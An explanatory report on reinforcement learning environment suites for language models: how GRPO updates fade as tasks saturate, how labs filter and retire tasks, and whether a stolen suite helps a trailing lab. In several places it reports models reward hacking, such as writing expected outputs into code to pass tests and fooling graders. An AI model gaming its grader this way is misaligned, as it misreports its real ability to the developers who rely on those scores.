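# How long reinforcement learning environments stay useful, and who gains from a stolen set

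## What an environment suite is and why a solved task stops teaching

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use it heavily on large language models, after the models have learned to predict text. They give the model practice tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a bug that makes a test fail. The simulated setting in which the model works on a task is called an *environment*. Labs spend a lot on these. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in the following year.

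Environments are software, so a thief can copy them. They also become less useful for training a model as it improves, because a model that solves a task every time learns almost nothing more from it.

### One task, from instruction to score

Suppose a public code library returned the wrong weekday for dates before 1900 until a programmer fixed the bug and added a test that catches it. A lab can turn this fix into a task by restoring the repository to its state before the fix, hiding the new test, and writing an instruction that describes the bug. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, does this on a large scale. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each package contains a problem statement, a runnable snapshot of the repository, a reference fix, and a program that checks the result. Reflection runs that program before and after applying the reference fix. The check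 must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the fix must not break anything that worked before.

In this example, the environment is the repository snapshot with its operating system and tools. The *task* is the instruction, together with its starting state and its *grader*, the program that runs the tests and returns a score.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from reinforcement learning projects, describes how a model attempts a task in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software issues. The model issues a command inside a sealed container with no internet connection, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits its change. The repository's tests then run, and the score is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. In Reflection's training run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2 percent took longer than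 an hour.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model may fix the weekday bug on one attempt and break something else on the next. Its *pass rate* on the task, written $p$, is the share of its rollouts that succeed. If 16 of 64 rollouts pass, the estimate of $p$ is 25 percent.

Researchers use these terms loosely, and many papers write "verifier" for grader and "prompt" for task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of hidden states, the actions open to the model, the rule by which actions change the state, what the model can observe, and the reward. That definition places the grader inside the environment. In this report, the grader belongs to the task, because two tasks in the same environment usually need different graders.

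### The layers of a suite

A lab's *suite* is everything it has built or bought for this kind of practice. Some layers take more work to make than others, and they can lose their value at different times.

An environment suite consists mostly of individual tasks. Reflection collected several million tasks from open repositories, vendors and its own software, and kept nearly one million for its main training run. In coding, an environment often holds just one task, since preparing another repository takes little work.

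A simulated application, by contrast, might support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal and Excel. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes the tasks for a copied site, each with a short program that inspects the site's final state and returns pass or fail. One task is to sort a list of apartments by price and report the name and price of the first. Once the model being trained has mastered that task, the same site can be used for another.

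Graders range from a comparison of two strings to a language model that marks an essay against a list of criteria. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026), a taxonomy of environments, recommends programmatic checks wherever the task allows them, because they are faster and more consistent than a model's judgement. Even programmatic checks need fixing once they are in use. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model with 106 billion parameters, describes a rule-based mathematics checker that rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so the team had a second model re-examine every answer marked wrong. Reflection had the opposite problem, because its model could pass tests without solving the task, for instance by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The company added a judge model to back up the tests and kept revising the judge's instructions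 as the model found new tricks. A mature grader therefore reflects a good deal of what its developers have learned about how models cheat.

Task generators produce tasks in quantity. *TRACE* (2026) defines a generator as a function that takes a random seed and returns a task with its starting state, rules and success criteria, so a new seed gives a new task. Other generators convert existing material. The pipeline in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the developer Z.ai, starts from real software issues and the changes that resolved them, works out how to install each repository, and extracts the relevant tests. Reflection also has agents delete a working feature from a repository and then has the model rebuild it. Generation can be very cheap, with *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reporting 1,040 environments for 80 dollars in fees to a commercial model, but Lee argues that the quality of graders,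 not the price of generation, now limits this approach.

The last layer is the record of pass rates, which labs keep because they need to know which tasks are worth running. Senghaas and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt each of 21,200 mathematics problems eight times and stored the results, about 170,000 rollouts for one subject. They used these records to drop problems that were too easy. During training, they sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools as new results came in.

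### How a group of scores becomes an update

The usual way to learn from such tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its idea is to judge each attempt against other attempts by the same model at the same task. One step goes like this:

1. The trainer picks a task and has the current model attempt it $G$ times. These rollouts form a *group*. DeepSeek used groups of 64 in its original experiment; *DAPO* (2025), an influential variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16; eight is also common.
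2. The grader scores every rollout, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the *advantage* of rollout $i$.

4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights so that the words and commands in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits how much a single step can change the model, and in the original version a penalty also keeps it close to a reference copy.

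Suppose two of the $G = 8$ rollouts on the weekday bug pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update favours whatever the two successful attempts did and the other six did not. Later in training, when seven of the eight pass, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Later still, when all eight pass, the mean is 1, every reward minus the mean is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. The task also contributes nothing when all eight fail. A group in which all rollouts get the same score is a *zero-variance group*.

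The signal fades before it disappears. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass-or-fail rewards and $k$ successes the update from one task equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \times (\text{average direction of successes} - \text{average direction of failures}).$$

A rollout's "direction" here is the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely. In a group of eight rollouts, the first factor is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when seven pass, and zero when all eight pass. The proof covers the first step on fresh rollouts and leaves out the cap and the penalty.

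The rollouts in a zero-variance group take as much compute to generate as any others. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems. The model failed all eight attempts or passed all eight on 51.4 percent of the problems. A trainer that drew problems from that pool at random would waste about half of its rollouts from the start.

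When tasks are too hard, the lack of a training signal is partly specific to GRPO. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) attributes it to subtracting the group mean, and proves that scoring against a fixed reference lets a model learn from a group of attempts that all fail. The update makes the observed failures less likely, which raises the chance of at least one success next time. Changing the algorithm offers no comparable help on tasks the model has nearly solved, because a model that already passes 99 percent of the time has only one percentage point left to gain on that task.

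A solved task can still teach the model something other than how to solve it. Reflection deducts a little for length, so the shorter of two correct rollouts scores higher and the model learns to be brief. A rubric with graded marks can also leave room for improvement after every attempt passes. But these lessons matter little if the lab wants the model to gain a new ability.

### The chance that a group is mixed

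How close to perfect must a model come before a task goes silent? With pass-or-fail scoring the answer takes one line. If rollouts succeed independently with probability $p$, all $G$ of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. What remains is the chance of a mixed group, which can produce an update:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma, and most recent work on choosing tasks relies on it in some form. The variance of a single pass-or-fail reward, $p(1-p)$, is a related quantity that measures how much the scores differ on average, while the first formula gives only the chance that they differ at all. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always fails or always succeeds.

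| Pass rate $p$ | Mixed group, $G = 8$ | Mixed group, $G = 64$ | Reward variance $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 0.020 |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% | 0.210 |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.090 |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 0.010 |

The formula holds up on real data. Bay and Yearick used a public set of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with 64 logged attempts by the model Llama-3.1-8B. For $G = 8$, the formula gave a zero-variance share of 44 percent, compared with 43 percent for groups drawn from the logs. Pass rates at the low end of the table also occur in practice. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model whose pass rate had collapsed to 2 percent. By the same formula, 85 percent of its groups of eight carried no signal.

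Larger groups keep a task useful for longer. With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures drops below one half once the pass rate exceeds about 92 percent. With 64 rollouts, that threshold is near 99 percent. On Bay and Yearick's problem set, going from 8 to 64 rollouts cut the share of groups with all successes or all failures from 44 to 17 percent. The share could not fall below 11 percent, because the logged model had solved that portion of the problems either every time or never.

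*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that compute rises in proportion to group size. At Reflection's median of 12 minutes per rollout, one task in one step takes about an hour and a half of total running time with eight rollouts and nearly thirteen hours with 64.

A large group also doesn't find failures more efficiently. At a pass rate of 99 percent, 64 rollouts contain at least one failure 47 percent of the time, whether the trainer runs them as one group or as eight groups of eight. When a group of 64 contains a single failure, the first factor in Bay and Yearick's formula is only 0.12, compared with 0.5 for an even split. A model can therefore still learn something from a nearly solved task, but the lab uses more and more compute for smaller and smaller gains, when the same machines could be working on a harder task.

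For this reason the *learnable range*, the band of pass rates in which a task gives a useful signal, has no natural limits and depends on group size, available compute and what other tasks are waiting. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested moving on at a pass rate of around 70 percent. In the table, 94 percent of groups of eight are still mixed at that rate, and the reward variance is 84 percent of its peak. The task still gives a useful signal at that point, so a lab that retires it does so because it has better uses for its rollouts.

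### Saturation describes a model and a task together

The pass rate $p$ depends on both the model and the task, and so does everything computed from it. Reflection's report defines difficulty as difficulty "for training a particular model". Under this definition, a task is too hard if all or nearly all rollouts in a group fail, and too easy if all or nearly all succeed. A task is *saturated* for a given model when that model solves it nearly every time. The pass rates recorded in a suite also depend on the model used to measure them. Senghaas and colleagues measured difficulty with a model of 4 billion parameters and used the results to select tasks for one of 106 billion, which gives a rough ordering of the tasks but not the pass rates of the model in training.

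As a model improves, some tasks become more useful for training and others less. In an example from Ellison and colleagues, the pass rate rises from 5 to 20 percent on a hard task and from 55 to 92 percent on an easier one. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures then rises from 34 to 83 percent on the hard task and falls from 99 to 49 percent on the easier one. A suite with a wide range of difficulty therefore gains useful tasks among the hard ones as it loses them among the easy ones, until the hard ones run out.

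The *owner* is the lab that built or commissioned the suite and trains on it first, and a *trailing lab* is a rival with weaker models. A task is *retired* when the owner drops it because its pass rate has risen too high. Its instruction, starting state and grader don't change. If the owner's model passes a retired task 99 percent of the time and the trailing lab's model passes it half the time, a group of eight attempts is mixed 8 percent of the time for the owner and 99 percent of the time for the trailing lab. The task would therefore be close to ideal practice material for the trailing lab.

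The gap can also work against the rival. A weaker model may fail every attempt at a task that the owner's model passes half the time, so the rival cannot yet use it. Real software tasks are known for this problem. *What Broke & Why* reports that its project failed on SWE-bench, where the reward was far sparser than in any of its mathematics or search tasks.

So the value of a suite depends on when it is used and who holds it. Training and general progress eventually make its tasks too easy to learn from. How quickly does that happen, and can the owner make the suite useful again? Does a trailing lab with a stolen copy get less from it than the owner did, because the copy is going out of date, or more, because a weaker model can still learn from tasks the owner's models already solve?

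## Four views of what a copied suite is worth

People who write about environments disagree about how long a suite keeps its value and about who would gain more from a copy of it. These are separate questions. Someone who expects tasks to go stale within months can still think that a trailing lab gains the most from a theft, because tasks the owner has outgrown may still be useful to the rival. Others who expect suites to last might think that the lasting value is in the builders' knowledge, which a thief wouldn't get by copying the suite.

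### Suites perish

Ben Anderson, who blogs as andersonbcdefg, makes this case as a warning to founders. Anderson agrees that selling environments to AI labs pays very well at the moment, but considers it a poor basis for a lasting company. Once models have a skill, Anderson argues, the value of the datasets and environments that teach it falls towards zero, partly because the models no longer need training on it. Anderson compares an environment to a rung on a ladder, which nobody needs once everyone has climbed past it. Models that have the skill can also produce unlimited practice material for it cheaply, so anything people built by hand has to compete with a nearly free substitute.

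The precedent is crowdwork. Before reinforcement learning took over, labs trained chat models on sample conversations and rankings of answers, most of them produced by poorly paid workers in developing countries. In 2023, studies began to show that language models did various text-labelling jobs better than these workers. The human-data companies kept growing, but they now hire software engineers and PhDs at 50 to 200 dollars an hour. Anderson expects the labs to drop these people too, once their skills stop improving models. In this history, total spending on data keeps rising while each kind of data becomes worthless, so the size of the market for environments doesn't count against Anderson's argument.

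Anderson thinks founders will find it harder to keep making new environments. If training on websites generalises at all, one more copy of a shopping site will teach a model very little, and builders will have to attempt something like a realistic simulator of heart surgery. They will also compete with unemployed computer science graduates, coding models, and free collections such as the hub run by the company Prime Intellect. Much of this concerns sellers' profits rather than theft, but two points also apply to stolen suites. If skills generalise, a task can lose its value before any lab has trained on it. And a stolen suite is worth only what it adds to the environments that anyone can download.

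A vendor has made a narrower argument about which layer of a suite carries the value. In Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless*, the company's co-founder Nirmal Krishnan argues that labs buy tasks, and that the environment is only a way of delivering them. A book of practice questions for the SAT, the American college entrance test, is only as good as its questions, and a student who already scores 1500 learns little from repeating the easiest ones. Krishnan finds that labs typically want tasks with a "pass@5" below 30 percent, meaning that the model has less than a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the condition is

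$$1 - (1-p)^5 < 0.3,$$

which works out to a pass rate $p$ below about 7 percent. Chakra Labs sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if Krishnan is right, labs pay mainly for the layer that goes stale fastest. Krishnan also wants tasks to be realistic and reliably gradable, and a task doesn't lose those qualities when models improve.

By this argument, a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the owner keeps ordering tasks slightly too hard for its newest model. Every month, more of the copy covers skills that models already have.

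Anderson's ladder argument has a gap here, because it covers only a rung that *everyone* has climbed past. A rung that only the leading lab has passed could still help the next climber. To show that the copy is also worthless to a trailing lab, Anderson would need the argument about substitutes, which is that the trailing lab could get cheap practice material from another model that already has the skill, and so wouldn't need the stolen tasks.

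### Suites last

Ibrahim Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) that the United States should stop its data vendors from selling to Chinese AI developers. He proposes extending a Justice Department rule that already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data. He calls training data a strategic asset because of how vendors make it.

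Early language models learned from internet text, which any lab could collect, but reinforcement learning environments have to be built, and building them takes experts. For one recent evaluation suite, the data company Mercor brought together 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. They spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software.

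The labs then run experiments to find out what the model still can't do, and come back to order new simulated workplaces, better grading or access to different experts. Dagher argues that years of such orders have concentrated the know-how in a few vendors, and cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market. Labs also pay four to five times as much for an environment that the vendor promises not to sell to anyone else. They would be unlikely to pay this premium if the environment were useless to their competitors.

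Part of the know-how is quality control. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, warns vendors in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that a broken environment makes the model worse. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against cheating. Someone who steals a well-tested suite gets the results of this checking, most of which are still useful after a model has mastered the tasks.

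Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that labs buy copies of websites once, often for about $20,000 each, and reuse them for future models. The labs also keep records of earlier runs and feed them into later training. Old environments can become parts of new ones. For example, a chat program, a browser and a code editor together make a more realistic software task, in which a simulated colleague can ask for a new feature halfway through.

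Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs typically reuse individual tasks too, across research and production runs. They assume five uses per task. A lab can fit five runs into a short period, so five uses don't necessarily mean that a task stays useful for long.

Dagher's argument is about sales, and it applies less well to theft. Much of what Dagher values stays with the vendor. A thief can't go back to the vendor and describe what its model got wrong, as a customer can. Repeat orders show that the vendors remain valuable, but customers would also reorder if individual tasks wore out quickly. Dagher does have a reason to worry about the files themselves, because a copy would save Chinese labs scarce compute and labour even where they could rebuild the data.

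Anderson and Dagher therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Anderson writes about the material that teaches one skill, while Dagher writes mostly about the ability to produce the next batch. A suite contains some of both, because its graders and task generators record part of what the builders learned. How long a copy stays useful depends a good deal on how much of that know-how the files contain.

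### A copy helps the trailing lab more

Nobody seems to have argued this view at length. The closest published statement is a remark by Kourabi and Patel, who think that the American vendor Surge AI sells environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. They believe this access "played a huge part" in improving the developers' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, environments can help a trailing lab a great deal. But Kourabi and Patel don't compare this with what similar environments did for American labs, and they are discussing purchased environments, not stolen ones. Vendors may adapt environments as well as reuse them, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which summarizes investigations by ChinaTalk and Forbes. An adapted set could suit a weaker model better than a stolen one would.

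Trent Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses an alleged theft from Mercor. In spring 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of the company's data, which was allegedly on sale to any number of buyers for a million dollars. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, over 1.5 million dollars. Kannegieter didn't know how much training data the haul contained, but expected labs close behind the leaders to go after it, and described the American lead in specialised data as rapidly vanishing. Kannegieter also asks why anyone would keep paying to create such data if thieves can get it.

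The rest of the case is that a weaker model can still learn from tasks the owner has retired. The copy could also be better organised for learning than anything the owner had when its own models were that weak. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a good environment has a "smooth gradient" of difficulty. If a leading lab keeps its retired tasks, its suite will have such a gradient, with tasks from several generations of models and pass-rate records to put them in order. A thief gets every level at once and can move up as fast as its model learns, while the owner had to wait for someone to build each one.

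The thief also avoids paying for some of the owner's mistakes, such as tasks that turned out to be impossible and graders that models learned to fool. A grader that developers have hardened against a strong model will probably work against a weaker one, although the weaker model may find a new way to fool it.

The trailing lab can easily gain more from a retired task than the owner gains from it now, because the owner gains almost nothing. This view is much harder to defend if "more" means more than the owner gained when the task was new, since the trailing lab's model would have to improve further on the same material. Even if it did, the stolen tasks would mostly teach abilities that the owner's model already has, so they could help the trailing lab catch up but wouldn't by themselves put it ahead.

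### A copy helps the trailing lab less

Nobody has written a full-length defence of the opposite view either. Its parts come from practitioners and analysts who were mostly writing about how to build, buy or protect training data.

Sean Cai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, advises data companies to build tasks "one step" above what current models can do. Cai considers a task suitable for training if a model fails it on the first attempt but has a 30 percent chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. If the model still hasn't solved it after 200 attempts, Cai considers the task a benchmark and no use as a training target. A task that is one step above the owner's model may be several steps above a weaker model.

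Long tasks make this worse. Cai points out that a long job can run to hundreds of actions, and that one early error can ruin the attempt. If a job has 200 steps and every step has to go right, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes in about 13 percent of its attempts, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes in about 0.2 percent. In a group of eight rollouts, the first model has a 68 percent chance of producing both successes and failures, and the second has a 2 percent chance. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the true difference is usually smaller. Still, a slightly less reliable model can learn almost nothing from a task that is good training for a more reliable one. The owner's newest tasks, which it most wants to keep to itself, are the most likely to be like this.

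A thief who also obtained records of the owner's successful rollouts could get around part of the problem. The trailing lab could train its model to imitate those records, a method called supervised fine-tuning, which works even if the model has never solved the task itself. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that trailing labs already tend to prefer this method because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. That remark also supports the sceptical view, since the suite doesn't include the software for running huge numbers of rollouts and training on the results.

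Running the tasks costs money too. Erdil and colleagues, who run Mechanize, a company that builds tasks, estimated what a lab would soon be spending. They assumed groups of 64 rollouts, 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per rollout, and a price of 15 dollars per million tokens, which is what customers then paid for the model Grok 4:

$$64 \times 0.5 \text{ million tokens} \times \$15 \text{ per million} = \$480$$

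This is the cost of using one task in one training run. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 stolen tasks would cost $48 million, even though the tasks were free. A smaller model or shorter rollouts would lower the cost.

Erdil and colleagues use the estimate to argue that labs should pay more for good tasks. They write that data and compute are complements, so a lab that spends far too little on one wastes most of what it spends on the other. By the same reasoning, a lab would gain a lot from a stolen suite if it had spare machines and few good tasks, but little if it had plenty of tasks and few machines.

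Several writers think compute is the tighter limit, or will become so. Kourabi and Patel, whose remark about Surge supports the opposite view, also write that most Chinese labs are at an early stage of scaling up reinforcement learning. They expect a domestic Chinese data industry to speed this up, "compute permitting". Kannegieter concludes from the Mercor breach that access to compute matters more once data can leak. Staff may also be short. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report from conversations with employees that Chinese labs typically assign too few people to finding faults in environments. A lab with this shortage would struggle to maintain a large suite built by others.

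### Where the views part

The four views come apart on five points:

1. How quickly does training use tasks up? If one training run is enough to exhaust most tasks, a suite lasts only as long as someone keeps replacing them. If it takes many runs, or if each new model has to learn the same skills again, the suite can serve several generations.
2. Can a lab make used-up tasks useful again? Anderson's argument is at its weakest if the owner can cheaply make old tasks harder, or get new ones out of old environments. A thief with the same files might be able to do this too.
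3. How quickly does general progress overtake tasks that nobody has trained on? Anderson expects skills to spread from one kind of task to another. If they spread fast, a stolen suite loses value even while it sits unused.
4. Do tasks built for a stronger model suit a weaker one? The case for a large gain relies on the retired tasks, and the case for a small gain relies on the newest ones. The answer therefore depends on the mix of difficulties in the suite and on how far behind the trailing lab is.
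5. Are environments what a trailing lab lacks? If it is shorter of compute, training systems or skilled staff, even a well-matched set of tasks will do little for it.

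## How quickly training uses tasks up

Labs have rules for deciding which tasks are still worth running, and these rules are good evidence of how long tasks last. Some apply once, before training starts, and others apply to every batch. A few remove a task permanently.

### Filtering before training

The simplest difficulty filter runs once. A reference model attempts every task several times, and the lab drops tasks whose pass rates are too low or too high. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (NAVER Cloud, 2025) describes such a filter for a Korean reasoning model. The reference model was the same model just before reinforcement learning, and the developers removed every task it always or never solved.

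This kind of filter becomes outdated because training changes the model. A task that was hard when it was measured may be easy a few hundred steps later, but it stays in the training set because nobody measures it again.

Repeating the measurement takes a lot of compute. Koyluoglu's problem set came with difficulty labels from a stronger model, but these labels identified only about a third of the problems that gave zero-variance groups for the small model in training. Measuring pass rates with the small model took about 304,000 rollouts, compared with 16,000 for one of the paper's main training runs. The measurement could be reused for many runs, but only if they started from the same model.

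Most of the tasks that a first filter removes are too hard for the model rather than used up. Before training, the small model solved 17.1 percent of Koyluoglu's problems every time and never solved 34.3 percent. A lab that deletes both groups loses hard tasks that a later model could use.

Filtering out both kinds left 18,454 problems, but 18 percent of the groups in the next training run still had zero variance. Some of this is due to chance. A task with a true pass rate of 90 percent gets through such a filter more than half the time, and 43 percent of its groups in training will then be all successes.

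### Filtering while training runs

An online filter uses the rollouts that training generates anyway. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, the trainer drops every zero-variance group from the batch. The paper reports that this brought substantial benefits beyond those of the offline filter, but does not quantify them.

Dropping groups leaves gaps in the batch. The GRPO variant DAPO fills them by generating groups for more tasks until the batch contains only mixed ones. If a share $u$ of groups has zero variance, the trainer has to generate on average

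$$\frac{1}{1-u}$$

groups for each one it keeps. That is two groups when half of them have zero variance, five at 80 percent and ten at 90 percent. A pool of tasks can therefore stop being worth using while it still contains thousands of learnable tasks, because finding them costs too much.

When Koyluoglu tested DAPO's method on the mathematics problems, it dropped half of its groups and needed 137 rollouts per step to fill a batch of 64. NAVER's engineers generate spare rollouts in parallel, so their trainer rarely has to wait for replacements, but the discarded rollouts still use compute.

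Other developers filter tasks at intervals, using the current model. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra, trained in several stages of reinforcement learning. Between major stages, Zyphra had the latest version of the model attempt the tasks again, first in its quick-answer mode and then reasoning at length, which was closer to training conditions but with a lower length limit. Each time, Zyphra removed the easiest tasks, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved.

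Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with a model that checks medical reasoning. Before each round of training, the current model made eight attempts at every candidate task. They kept only tasks where the attempts received different scores, a rule they credit to Khatri and colleagues (2025), and drew more candidates until they had 20,000. They had the resources for only two rounds, so their results give little evidence of how long the pool would have lasted.

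### Predicting which groups will be mixed

Discarding is wasteful because the lab has to generate a group before finding out that it is useless. Several methods try to predict which groups will be useless. GRESO, for example, skips a task with a probability that grows with each consecutive zero-variance group. Such methods need a history for every task, which large pools often lack. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, the average task came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times.

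Koyluoglu's own method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum, pools what it learns across similar tasks. It works like this:

1. Before training, sort the tasks into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right.
2. For each bin, keep an estimate of how much the scores within a group currently vary, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
3. To choose a task, draw a random plausible value for every bin, take the bin with the highest draw, and pick one of its tasks at random.
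4. After grading the rollouts, update the estimate for that bin and make the estimates for unused bins slightly more uncertain.

Because of the last step, a neglected bin occasionally produces a high draw and gets another try. This can bring back tasks that were once far too hard for the model, after it has improved.

The table compares four methods on the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, after 250 steps of eight tasks each. The untrained model had an accuracy of 37.5 percent.

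| Method | Zero-variance groups in training | Rollouts per step | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46% | 64 | 40.2% |
| Offline filter | 18% | 64 | 41.2% |
| Discard and resample (DAPO) | 0%, after dropping half | 137 | 42.5% |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 11% | 64 | 42.3% |

Prediction thus matched discarding while using about half as many rollouts. The accuracy differences are less certain, since each figure averages only two runs and a single run varies by about 0.8 points. When Koyluoglu trained a larger share of the model's weights, the curriculum's lead over random choice shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5.

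Koyluoglu also compared the curriculum with random choice in ten set-ups with different group sizes and numbers of tasks per step. The share of zero-variance groups that the curriculum removed did not correlate with the accuracy it gained. Counting these groups is a good way to measure wasted compute, but it poorly measures how much a model can still learn from a set of tasks.

### Retiring a task for good

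Online filters and predictors leave solved tasks in the pool. Some developers instead remove, or retire, these tasks, and they use quite different cut-offs.

The POLARIS training recipe, as Koyluoglu describes it, first drops every task that the model solves in all eight attempts. At the end of each stage, it also drops tasks with a pass rate above 90 percent. Washbourne and colleagues used a stricter limit in their first stage, which had 84,604 tasks with earlier pass rates of at most 75 percent, most of them much lower. One person suggested to Barber and Denain that a lab might move on even earlier, at a pass rate of around 70 percent.

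For the hardest tasks, several of their interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One founder worried that a task nobody has ever solved might be impossible. A person can rule this out by solving the task without seeing the answer.

| Source of the rule | Drops as too easy | Drops as too hard | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK* | 100% | 0% | Before training; also from each batch |
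| POLARIS | 100%, later above 90% | Nothing | Before training and after each stage |
| Washbourne and colleagues | Above 75% | Not specified | Before the first stage |
| Barber and Denain's interviewees | Around 70% | Below 2–3% | No fixed point |

A lab may drop a task that its model still fails one time in ten, both because it has better uses for the rollouts and because graders make mistakes. Washbourne and colleagues found that small grading errors matter more as a model gets close to solving a task every time. If a model always solves a task but the grader wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct answers, the only differences in reward within a group of attempts come from the grader's mistakes, and training on them pushes the model away from good answers. When learning stalled, the team could usually trace the problem to tasks that were too easy, tasks that were impossible within the length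 limit, or faults in the grader or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

The case against permanent removal is stronger for hard tasks than for easy ones. Koyluoglu describes MobileRL, which trains phone-operating agents and removes a task after the model has failed it for several passes through the data. But a study of search agents kept such tasks, and during training about 20 percent of the distinct queries went from groups of attempts that all got the same score to groups with mixed scores. Removing easy tasks carries a smaller risk that the model may later forget how to do them and the lab won't notice.

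### What longer runs show

The most direct measure of shelf life would be the share of saturated tasks at each point in training. Koyluoglu comes close by extending two of the set-ups to 1,000 steps. With random choice and groups of eight, the share of zero-variance groups stayed at about half throughout.

That is weak evidence that the suite stays useful as training continues. Training used eight tasks at each of 1,000 steps, which makes 8,000 draws from a pool of 37,970, so most tasks never came up. The model also improved very little, from 37.5 percent accuracy to about 40.5.

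The share of zero-variance groups can also stay nearly constant while tasks move from too hard to too easy. On the same problems, Koyluoglu found that a model with 4 billion parameters had nearly the same share as the one with 1.7 billion, at about 52 percent. But the larger model always solves about 27 percent of the problems, according to a statistical model fitted to its results, compared with 17 percent for the smaller one.

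Signs of wear are clearer within the bins. Over 500 steps with tasks chosen at random, scores varied less on tasks that the untrained model had solved seven times out of eight, and slightly more on those it had solved two times out of eight. The curriculum concentrated on the middle bins and raised the pass rate on tasks first solved four times out of eight from 51 to 58 percent. By then, the average task in that bin had come up 0.8 times. The curriculum also shifted towards harder tasks, and its share of zero-variance groups rose from 10.7 to 14.2 percent over 1,000 steps.

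Washbourne and colleagues used their tasks more heavily. Their batches had 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each. If each step used one batch, the 232 steps of the first stage covered only about a third of its 84,604 tasks. The main stage, on mathematics and code, had two phases. The first used 18,656 tasks for 384 steps, or about 2.6 times each, and the second used 12,092 tasks for 464 steps, or about 4.9 times each. The actual number of attempts was higher, because the trainer also discarded zero-variance groups. A developer may therefore use a task about five times within one phase of a single run. The drop in task counts between phases doesn't measure how quickly tasks stopped being useful, because the phases used different mixtures of material.

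Mixed groups don't guarantee further progress either. Koyluoglu also trained a financial research agent whose reports a judge scored against long lists of criteria. Two reports almost never got the same score, so only 1.1 percent of groups had zero variance. Yet under the curriculum the agent stopped improving after ten steps, or 160 draws from a set of 352 questions. This was a single run, but it suggests that a lab with graded scores can't rely on zero-variance groups to detect when a suite has stopped helping.

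### Easier tasks usually go first

Training tends to use up the easier tasks in a suite first. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, explains why. It starts from Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This makes a task's weight in the update proportional to its reward variance, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The weight is highest when the pass rate is 50 percent.

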